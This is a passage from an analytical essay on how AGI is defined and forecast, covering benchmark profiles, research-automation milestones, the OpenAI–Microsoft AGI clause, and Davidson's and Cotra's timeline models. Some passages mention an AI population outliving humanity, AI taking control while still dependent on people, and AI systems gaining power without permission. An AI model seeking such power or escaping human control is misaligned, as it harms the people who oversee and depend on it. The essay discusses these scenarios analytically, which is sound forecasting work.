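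In DeepMind's procedure, testers first give a system a wide range of tasks for each ability, keeping the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, under the same conditions and with the same tools. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each ability. The result is a profile of ten percentiles instead of a total score, which could be high even if the system scored zero on one ability. A low percentile on any ability shows that the system lacks human generality.

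The sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education, chosen to represent the population. *Levels of AGI* makes a different comparison. Most adults can't program, so a mediocre AI programmer would beat the median person in a representative sample but lose to the median professional programmer. The same system can therefore be above or below "the 50th percentile", depending on the comparison group.

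So far this is mainly a plan for measuring progress. DeepMind says the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition have large gaps, and the paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems. Even a system that scored at the 99th percentile for all ten abilities would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from the result, because no set of tests covers everything people can do.

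### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Critics can object that all these numbers reflect researchers' decisions and are no evidence of where general intelligence begins. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a version of this point about *A Definition of AGI*. It grants that the psychological theory gives the definition some stability, because people who want to announce or deny AGI can't rewrite the theory to suit themselves. But someone still has to decide how to turn human tests into AI tests, how much each ability counts and how to combine the results.

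The same theory can be turned into quite different scales. One standard version has sixteen broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps only five areas and gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50%.

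Smaller changes, such as reweighting the abilities, also matter. If the three memory abilities in *A Definition of AGI* counted double, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 50%, and a straight line through the reweighted GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores would reach 100% in mid-2030. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted double instead, GPT-5's score would rise to 66% and the line would reach 100% in early 2028. Neither choice is obviously wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally partly because nobody knows how important each one is for an AI system. For example, on-the-spot reasoning predicts how well people do on other mental tests, but it may not do so for machines.

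The method of combining the scores can matter even more than the weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares different kinds of average because a severe weakness in one area usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole. An ordinary average lets GPT-5's high mathematics score offset its low memory score. A geometric average, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero.

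More precise numbers don't remove the problem. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical requirements for each level, and those for "self-improving AI" include continuous improvement in some area for at least seven days. The paper treats such figures as defaults that users may tighten, which is sensible, since it is hard to see why the number should be seven rather than five or ten.

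One reply is that fusion engineers also choose their targets. "Breakeven" can mean that a reaction releases more energy than the fuel received, or that a power plant produces more electricity than it uses, which is much harder. People can still measure progress in fusion if they specify which target they mean.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an arbitrary threshold must be useless, but it doesn't make the two fields equally predictable. An engineer who knows how much energy a reaction releases can calculate how efficient the rest of the plant would have to be to produce net electricity. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI system whose score rises from 57% to 80%, because nobody knows what the extra 23 points would enable it to do in a job. DeepMind acknowledges that researchers still have to find out how the ten abilities in its framework relate to real-world performance.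 Until they do, forecasters can't use even a well-defined score to judge how close a system is to anything that matters.

### Milestones in AI research

AI companies have started to measure how much of their own research AI systems can do, which is closer to real work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

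OpenAI did the measuring itself. Help Net Security, a computer security news site, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Such a system may save researchers a lot of time, but it is some way from working alone. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and because the intern's tasks must be "well-defined", someone has to come up with a promising question and turn it into a task before the intern can start.

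Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a continuous measure. In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, the company reported that its AI model Claude "led" less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. People supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed, so the company that published the result also built both Claude and the models that rated it.

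Assuming the February figure was exactly 1%, the share will reach 100% in early 2028 if it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, or in November 2026 if it keeps multiplying by 26 over the same interval. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which projection is closer to the truth, or whether the share will level off at, say, 40%.

Claude's share of all research can also change for reasons that have little to do with ability. If AI labour is cheap, Anthropic may run thousands of small experiments that it would never have paid people to run. That would raise Claude's share even if Claude hadn't taken over any work people used to do. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by judging a system on what it can do instead of how widely people use it, but their approach requires the test that nobody has yet built.

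Human researchers might build AGI without much help from AI, so the chance of AGI by a given year can be higher than the chance of an automated AI researcher by then. Research automation is useful to forecasters mainly because it could speed up everything after it, which is why AI Futures uses its automated coder as a milestone.

### What researchers would watch for

Another way to find milestones is to ask the people who build AI systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) did this for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, the source of the 10,000-line coding test and the tenfold productivity boost. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews were about automating AI research, which is a narrower subject than AGI.

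Some other suggestions are also specific. A researcher at a nonprofit wanted to see an AI system train a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) with very little human help, and thought this would be meaningful even if the system couldn't do it reliably. A PhD student would be impressed if an AI system proposed a new approach to the later stages of training and showed that it worked on a large model. A startup founder suggested watching whether AI systems become less "spiky", or uneven in their abilities, because a system might need to be good at every part of research before it could keep improving itself.

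Fifteen of the participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the first to be harder to automate. OpenAI's research intern mostly carries out ideas, whereas an automated researcher would also have to come up with them. The time OpenAI took to reach the first goal may therefore be a poor guide to how long the second will take.

The participants also disagreed about whether there is a known path to automating AI research. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics were more likely to see obstacles that need new ideas. The company researchers have seen more of the latest systems, but they also have commercial reasons to be optimistic, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to take jobs there. The two groups would give a forecaster very different lists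 of the remaining steps.

Outsiders may not see some of these milestones happen. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release such models to the public. One participant, who works on forecasting, suggested treating this secrecy as a milestone too. It would be an unusual milestone, because the evidence for it would be a lack of new evidence about the others.

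The same forecaster raised a more basic problem when interviewed about red lines, thresholds that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people are worried about. This applies to milestones in general. Everyone can agree on whether a system has trained a 7-billion-parameter model by itself, but a company could build a system that does this and little else. "AI can do AI research" is much closer to what people care about, but they could argue for years about whether it had been achieved.

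### Which abilities depend on which

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a method for finding out which AI achievements are needed for others, which a list of impressive achievements doesn't show. Experts name the abilities that AI would need, then draw a diagram with an arrow from each ability to the ones it would help make possible. An ability with many arrows leading out of it is a "canary", after the birds that warned miners of poisonous air. Progress on it should give early warning of progress on other abilities.

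Cremer and Whittlestone apply this to high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do people's work. They chose flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations, as one of their canaries because it might make continual learning and other abilities possible. Four years later, Hendrycks and colleagues tested actual systems and reached a compatible conclusion, calling long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck.

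The diagram helps identify which milestones AGI requires, which the scores and levels mostly don't address. But its arrows represent what experts believe about systems that don't exist yet, and the success of large context windows shows that developers can sometimes get part of the benefit of an ability without building the ability itself. The arrows also don't indicate how long each step will take. If researchers solved flexible memory tomorrow, the diagram would show which abilities to watch for next, but a forecaster would still have to guess whether they were months or decades away.

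### AI that could survive without people

An essay from early 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, suggests replacing AGI with a milestone that is harder to water down. It responds to a claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI. The author disputes this, partly because the model couldn't run a profitable vending machine, but finds the argument not very interesting and tries to avoid the term AGI.

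The proposed milestone is a "completely self-sufficient AI population". AI systems would meet this definition if they, together with their chips, robots and power stations, could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to repair the electricity grid, mine quartz, manufacture chips and find new materials when the old ones ran out. The author thinks AI could reach this milestone within five years and is more likely than not to reach it within ten.

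This criterion is more vivid than "most cognitive tasks", and it brings out disagreements that the term AGI can hide. Someone who thinks Claude Opus 4.5 was already an AGI may still find it absurd that AI could run the world's chip factories alone by 2036. AI would also have to reach this milestone to outlast humanity, since systems that killed everyone before they could look after themselves would soon shut down too. The author warns, however, that AI systems might take control while they still depended on people for physical work.

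A self-sufficient AI population is a much later milestone than AGI on most definitions, since it needs robots and factories as well as intelligence. It also depends on what people decide to build. If people kept running the power stations, the AI population would not be self-sufficient, even if AI systems were capable of running them. Morris and colleagues would count this against the definition, because legal and social obstacles could delay the milestone long after the technology was ready. The author prefers a milestone that depends on what is actually built, and expects companies in the AI industry to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to. That is a forecast about business and regulation, and someone who doubts it should give a later date even if they agree about the technology.

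Nobody can run the decisive test. The author expects an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, while people still perform a few tasks. Observers could count the remaining workers but still not know whether the AI systems would manage without them.

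## The view that AGI is not a threshold at all

Most proposed milestones for AGI are hard to pin down. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for the right test. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they argue that no level of capability has special significance. They think a company's announcement that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

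Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could mistake the explosion and because its effects were immediate. It helped end the Second World War quickly and had a lasting effect on world politics. They expect AGI to be hard to recognize and to have no immediate effects.

They base their argument about effects on the history of technology. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganize themselves. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable mainly for how long it lasted. They expect AI to spread in the same way, while people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. They also don't expect the first country with AGI to dominate the others, because knowledge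 about AI spreads quickly. They estimate that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in 2025.

On the dangers, they distinguish between *capability*, which is how well a system solves the tasks people give it, and *power*, which is how much it can change its surroundings. Proving a new theorem takes only capability, but ordering laboratory materials or directing experiments also takes power, which people can refuse to give to even a very capable system. Many AI safety researchers doubt two assumptions behind this argument: that companies under competitive pressure will refuse, and that a capable system couldn't get power without permission.

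### Three kinds of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests, and find a serious fault in each kind.

OpenAI defines AGI by its impact, requiring AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that met this definition would certainly matter, but laboratory tests could not establish that a system had met it. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. Workplaces are also too messy to simulate convincingly, so people would find out whether AI could do most jobs only after trying to use it everywhere.

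Definitions based on internal workings require a system to understand causes, reason or learn as people do. Researchers can't easily observe these qualities, so they test for behaviour that seems to require them, most famously with the Turing test. Sooner or later, someone builds a system that passes such a test without having the quality. These definitions might also identify AGI too late to be useful, because AI could transform the economy long before it resembled a person in every way.

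Most definitions of AGI are based on behaviour, usually benchmark scores. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", for instance, depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can train a system to pass such exams without making it useful at work. A system can also score highly by using outside software. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a more competent version of OpenAI's o3 that could search the web and run programs. It would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine, even though language models are mediocre players at best.

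They conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but those effects depend on what companies and governments do after a system's release.

The argument is that any definition of AGI has one of two problems. If AGI is defined by test results, people can recognize it on the day it appears, but it may not make much difference to anything. A definition based on effects guarantees that AGI is important, but then nobody can confirm its arrival for years. This is convincing as long as researchers don't know how test results relate to effects, which Google DeepMind admits is still unknown for its own ten abilities. If they found out, a test could identify an important system before its effects appeared. The essay therefore gives good reasons to think that nobody has an adequate threshold today, but weaker reasons to think that there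 can't be one.

The writer Jasmine Sun reached a similar conclusion from the history of the term. Her essay *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news, describes how definitions have moved towards things people can measure and achieve. An early one, from the researcher Ben Goertzel, required a reasonable degree of self-understanding, whereas most recent ones are about performance at human tasks. Sun considers AGI more a shared ambition than a technical milestone. She expected that a company would declare it had reached AGI, people would argue online about whether it counted, and the world would look much the same as the day before.

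### What a date for AGI would mean

If AGI isn't an event, a prediction that it will arrive in 2031 is neither true nor false until someone specifies what counts as AGI. Similarly, we can't say in which year a town became a city without a definition of a city. Once people agree that a city has at least 100,000 inhabitants, a census can settle the question, but until then a more accurate census wouldn't help.

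Some statements about vague categories are still clearly true or false. On one philosophical account of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the vague word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose there are three reasonable criteria for AGI, and AI systems meet the first in 2025, the second in 2031 and the third in 2045. Then "AGI will exist by 2020" is false and "AGI will exist by 2050" is true. "AGI will exist by 2035" is neither, because systems will have met only two of the three criteria by then.

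A probability is ambiguous in the same way. A forecaster who gives AGI a 70% chance by 2035 might be 70% sure that AI will meet a particular criterion by then, or might be almost certain how capable AI will be in 2035 but unsure whether people will call it AGI. More evidence about technical progress would reduce the first kind of uncertainty but do little to reduce the second.

If people can recognize AGI only by its effects, they have to wait to find out whether a forecast was right. It might take until 2046 to tell from economic data that a system released in 2031 was AGI. Such a forecast would partly be about how businesses and regulators behave in the meantime, and the forecaster would not get the prompt feedback that Armstrong and Sotala consider important for good judgement.

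People can still forecast AI's capabilities or effects if AGI is not a threshold. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, whom Sun quotes, suggested measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A forecaster could predict that this fraction will reach 30% by 2035 without claiming that anything special happens at 30%. The forecast would still need a definition of "acceptably", but it would not depend on where AGI begins.

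### A contract that needed a criterion

For OpenAI and Microsoft, billions of dollars once depended on the meaning of AGI. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in exchange for access to its technology. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, OpenAI insisted that exclusive rights to the technology would return to it once it achieved AGI. Reuters thinks Microsoft probably found this easy to concede at the time.

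The companies later adopted a financial test. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site. According to the report, an undisclosed 2023 agreement said OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

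A profit threshold is harder to check than it seems, because the reported wording referred to systems *able* to generate the profits, and people could disagree about whether a system that hasn't yet done so qualifies. Profit also has no fixed relation to intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a fairly narrow product, or build a system that could do every job and earn little from it because competitors offered the same thing.

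Fortune (2025) reported that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. It had a financial interest in the answer, because it was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue and could largely stop once AGI arrived. Microsoft (2025) then announced new terms with OpenAI, under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would share its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

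The announcement didn't specify who would sit on the panel or what standard they would apply. In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement at the time, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but didn't say what it was.

Reuters compares the arrangement with catastrophe bonds, in which investors cover losses from rare disasters. Some early bonds had opaque terms, and one reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over a 2008 hurricane. The industry has since moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs similarly promise extra payments if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a given date. AGI had no comparable measurement or regulator, so OpenAI and Microsoft created a panel to decide whether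 it had been reached.

As far as anyone knows, the panel never had to make it. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone.

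The two companies thus replaced a disputed event with dates and a sum of money. AGI may still have a usable criterion, because forecasters need only one that lets them score predictions. OpenAI and Microsoft needed one that would survive a lawsuit, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. But their history shows the risk of leaving the criterion until later, when people may have a large stake in the answer.

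### People who think AGI is already here

Other people agree that AGI has no sharp boundary and conclude that AI is already past it. In their Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a person can do. They accept that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, but think people can recognize clear cases. For example, humans are generally intelligent and a pocket calculator isn't, however good it is at arithmetic.

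Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the three tiers into which Chen and colleagues divide the evidence. The lowest tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest includes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the leading language models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third for AGI, since very few people have reached it, and they don't require an AI system to be free of errors or to master every field.

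Hendrycks and colleagues, who had given GPT-5 only 57%, disagree with Chen and colleagues mainly about how many gaps a general intelligence may have. Hendrycks's group considers a lack of long-term memory enough to disqualify a system. Chen's group points out that people also have gaps, and that an intelligence very different from ours may have different ones.

Chen and colleagues also disagree with OpenAI's definition about autonomy. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, supposing that it answered accurately but only when asked, and they would call such an oracle intelligent. It wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires "highly autonomous" systems. It would also affect employment differently from a system that could manage a project for a month.

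In the discussion at Daily Nous, several philosophers objected to the commentary. Tim Maudlin argued that performance alone can't establish intelligence, because a large enough table of stored answers could in principle perform just as well. He thinks people reasonably infer intelligence from another person's answers because they know the answers come from a human brain. A computer's answers come from something else, so the same inference may fail. This objection is serious if the question is whether AI is intelligent, but it matters much less for forecasting AI's effects on work, because an employer could replace workers with the table if it was cheap enough.

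People who say that AGI has arrived also give different dates. The economist Tyler Cowen thought he saw it in o3 in the spring of 2025. Reuters reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said late that year that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, calls OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra AGI, although he had put AGI's arrival in March 2026, six months before Astra came out.

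OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). He was more cautious in a longer statement quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He predicted that people will look back in a couple of years and date AGI to about this time, and "it might be about this model". Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he treats the date as something to settle in retrospect. OpenAI didn't formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

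ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the puzzle benchmark on which Astra achieved one of its most impressive results, denied that the result proved AGI. The puzzles have closed environments and fixed rules, unlike the real world. Astra's other results also don't clearly show that it meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. The score doesn't show how well people would do on the same tasks, but it is weak evidence that AI now outperforms them at most such work.

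### How quickly capabilities have effects

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that even a dramatic advance in capability will take a long time to affect the economy. Software is a good test of this because programmers adopted AI unusually early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

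The gap between activity and releases supports the prediction. The essay emphasizes slow adoption, but that can't fully explain the gap, because these programmers were already using AI. Part of the explanation may be that releasing software involves work AI hasn't made much faster, such as deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing what doesn't work.

A simple formula shows how much such work can matter. If AI makes a share s of a project k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of:

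1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Suppose the 180% increase means that coding became 2.8 times as fast, and the 30% increase means that whole projects became 1.3 times as fast. The formula then gives coding a share of about 36%, so even infinitely fast coding would increase releases by only about 56%. This is a rough illustration, since 180% was the largest effect in the study and more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. But it shows how a large improvement in one skill can have a modest effect on the finished product.

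Some capabilities can have effects without wide adoption. OpenAI says Astra is the first model to cross the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework, meaning it can find unknown security flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks largely by itself. During testing, according to Business Standard, it found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, Google's browser engine. OpenAI responded by restricting the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. Crossing a narrow threshold therefore immediately changed what a company did, and an attacker with the same capability wouldn't have to wait for other businesses to reorganize. This is an exception to the idea that effects take decades, though the threshold concerned hacking, not general intelligence.

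AI research could be a more important exception. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without finding customers or waiting for new laws. If the model helps researchers build a better one, which then helps them build the next, AI could improve very quickly while most of the economy has hardly begun to use it. Sun describes Anthropic as trying to automate AI research first.

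The history of electricity is a poor answer to this argument, because the early effects would occur inside a few companies eager to use the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's better answer is that AI research has its own bottlenecks. Computing power is limited and expensive, some abilities may require data from the real world, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglect others that could lead to a breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that AI already does a significant part of AI research.

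By the same formula, research will go at most 1.56 times as fast if AI can speed up only 36% of the work, and at most ten times as fast if it can speed up 90%. A study of ordinary software projects can't settle the disagreement, which is largely about the share AI can speed up, and in particular about how much of the remaining time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips.

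Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be wrong and that AI systems might improve themselves at an ever-increasing rate. They think early warning of this is important, even though they expect the benefits to spread slowly in any case. They argue that definitions of AGI wouldn't provide that warning, because a system could qualify as AGI and be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without qualifying.

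An early warning also needs a criterion that people choose before the event. The Decoder reported that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want an automated AI researcher by 2028 and said they would "define what that means" when the time came.

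## The view that arrival can be forecast without milestones

People can agree on what would count as AGI without knowing how anyone will build it. Forecasters of other technologies are often in this position, and they have several methods that don't require a list of steps. They can look at how long similar projects took, extrapolate the growth of inputs such as computing power, or ask experts how far along the work is. Each method relies on an assumption instead of the missing steps, and people who disagree about the date often disagree about that assumption.

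### Counting years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks what probability someone should give to AGI arriving by a particular year if they had been in isolation since 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research. Each year, this person has heard only how much effort went into AI and that nobody had built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He ignores how close current systems seem to be because he wants to know what a forecaster should believe before considering that evidence.

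Davidson starts with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace's answer amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one when the sun rose and one when it didn't, and taking the fraction of days with a sunrise. If each year of AI research is a trial, 64 years without AGI up to 2020 give a 1/66 chance that it arrives the following year and about a 20% chance that it arrives in the 16 years to 2036.

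But with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the rule also gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have believed these figures in 1956.

Davidson's solution is to choose a more realistic *first-trial probability*, f, which is the chance of success in the first year. If f is 1/300, the imaginary record contains one success in 300 trials, and after n real failures it contains one success in 300 + n. The chance of success in the next year is therefore:

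1 / (1/f + n)

To get the chance of success within m years, we can work out the chance that every year fails. The next year fails with probability (1/f + n − 1) / (1/f + n), the year after that with probability (1/f + n) / (1/f + n + 1), and so on. When we multiply these fractions, each numerator cancels the previous denominator, leaving (1/f + n − 1) / (1/f + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

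m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

If nobody has built AGI yet, there had been 70 years of failure by 2026. For the next ten years, n is 70 and m is 10, and the result depends heavily on f:

| Where the value of f comes from | f | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of serious scientific fields, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society (an upper limit) | 1/130 | 4.8% |
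| Well-known mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Goals of serious scientific fields, conservative reading | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Bottom of Davidson's preferred range | 1/1000 | 0.9% |

These are base rates, meaning frequencies of success among comparable projects, but nobody knows which projects are comparable. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific and technical fields achieved in a median of 75 years. Because he picked successes, he also uses a more conservative figure. His best data are on mathematical conjectures, which he considers the least relevant comparison. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and takes 1/300 as his central estimate.

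Seventy years of failure to build AGI make little difference to the forecast of anyone who expected it to be hard. They reduce a yearly chance of 1/300 to 1/370, and a yearly chance of 1/1000 only to 1/1070. So a forecaster who gives AGI a very low chance by 2036 because of those failures must have thought from the start that it would probably take centuries.

### Why counting effort gives higher figures

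Counting calendar years ignores how much the field has grown. In another version of the model, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI. He sets the chance of success per trial so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before. Judging by published papers, AI research has grown by roughly 11% a year, so each year contains about two and a half times as many trials as it would in a field growing at the average rate.

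The 64 years of failure up to 2020 thus count as 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. With f at 1/300, the formula gives 40 / (300 + 159 + 39), or about 8%, twice the figure for plain calendar years. Faster growth adds both past failures and future chances, but the failures matter less when f is small.

Counting computing power instead gives 15%. Here a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system so far. Davidson expected that computation to grow quickly, because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more. He also gave half the weight to versions that start counting only recently, when computers became powerful enough for AGI to be at all plausible, and so mostly ignore the failures of earlier decades. He combined the versions, with some allowance for AGI being impossible, and reached about 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

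His conservative case assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. In the computing-power version, higher spending means more trials and so a higher chance of AGI.

### Does it matter that AGI may need several steps?

Under Davidson's formula, AGI could be achieved in any year, including the first. That seems wrong if AGI requires many separate achievements. He therefore tried models in which AGI has several independent parts, each with its own chance of success, and adjusted those chances so that the probability of completing every part within the first hundred years stayed the same.

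Adding parts raised the probability of AGI by 2036, from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. More parts make success in the first few decades much less likely, and since the total for the century is fixed, more of the probability falls in later decades, including the one before 2036. Models in which the steps come one after another behave similarly. After about fifty years, their yearly chances of AGI are within a factor of two of the original model's.

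This happens because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain, and there could be only one. Someone who knows that five hard steps remain should give a lower figure. The result also depends on holding the hundred-year probability fixed. Someone who concludes from the number of parts that AGI will take five hundred years will give a much lower figure for 2036.

A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of Davidson's model, objected that AGI research has no clear "first trial", so a first-trial probability is meaningless. Davidson argues that his method doesn't require literal trials. They are a convenient way to describe a forecaster's beliefs about the total effort AGI will take, and the forecaster could state those beliefs directly. I think the evidence he leaves out is a bigger concern.

 

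That evidence is about how close existing systems are to AGI, and many people consider it the most important kind. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving it out made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were clearly far from AGI. Someone impressed by the systems of 2026 could argue that leaving it out now makes the figures too low.

### Computing power in place of a path

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), and then when someone could afford that much. She defines TAI as AI that would make the world economy grow roughly ten times as fast if businesses used it wherever it was profitable.

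Nobody has trained such a system, so she bases her estimates on biology. One of these *anchors* is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. Another is the computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, about 10⁴¹. For comparison, training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

Cotra gives most weight to anchors that combine the brain's computing speed with what researchers know about training neural networks. They use this formula:

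training computation = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the system performs per second of experience, which she puts at around 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how many seconds of experience the system needs before it gets feedback on whether it did something well. D is the number of times it needs such feedback in training, which grows with the size of the system.

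Cotra was least sure about the horizon, H. A system that answers customer service calls gets useful feedback within minutes, and often on each word. But some human abilities may have evolved because of benefits that took years to appear, and a system might need equally long lessons to acquire them. As a rough illustration, suppose it needs 10¹⁵ lessons. If each lasts a second, training takes 10³¹ operations. If each lasts a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, training takes about 3 × 10³⁸ operations. Cotra's median estimates range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸, depending on the horizon.

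The forecast can still be useful despite this uncertainty, because exponential growth turns huge differences in computation into modest differences in time. If the computation available for training grows 3.6-fold every year, it grows tenfold in 1.8 years. An error of a factor of ten million in the estimated requirement would then shift the date by less than 13 years.

An error in the growth rate can throw a forecast off by more, as the essayist Scott Alexander describes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra had assumed that *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, would grow by a factor of roughly 3.6 a year, but the measured factor was 10.7. A trillionfold increase, roughly what Alexander has in mind, takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

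Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency actually tripled each year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it might require advances on several separate problems. She also warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

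Her original forecast centred on the early 2050s. When another analyst put the measured growth rates into Davidson's later version of the model, it gave 2030. Alexander thinks this supports the method, since correcting one or two numbers would have produced a forecast that many people in the field now find reasonable.

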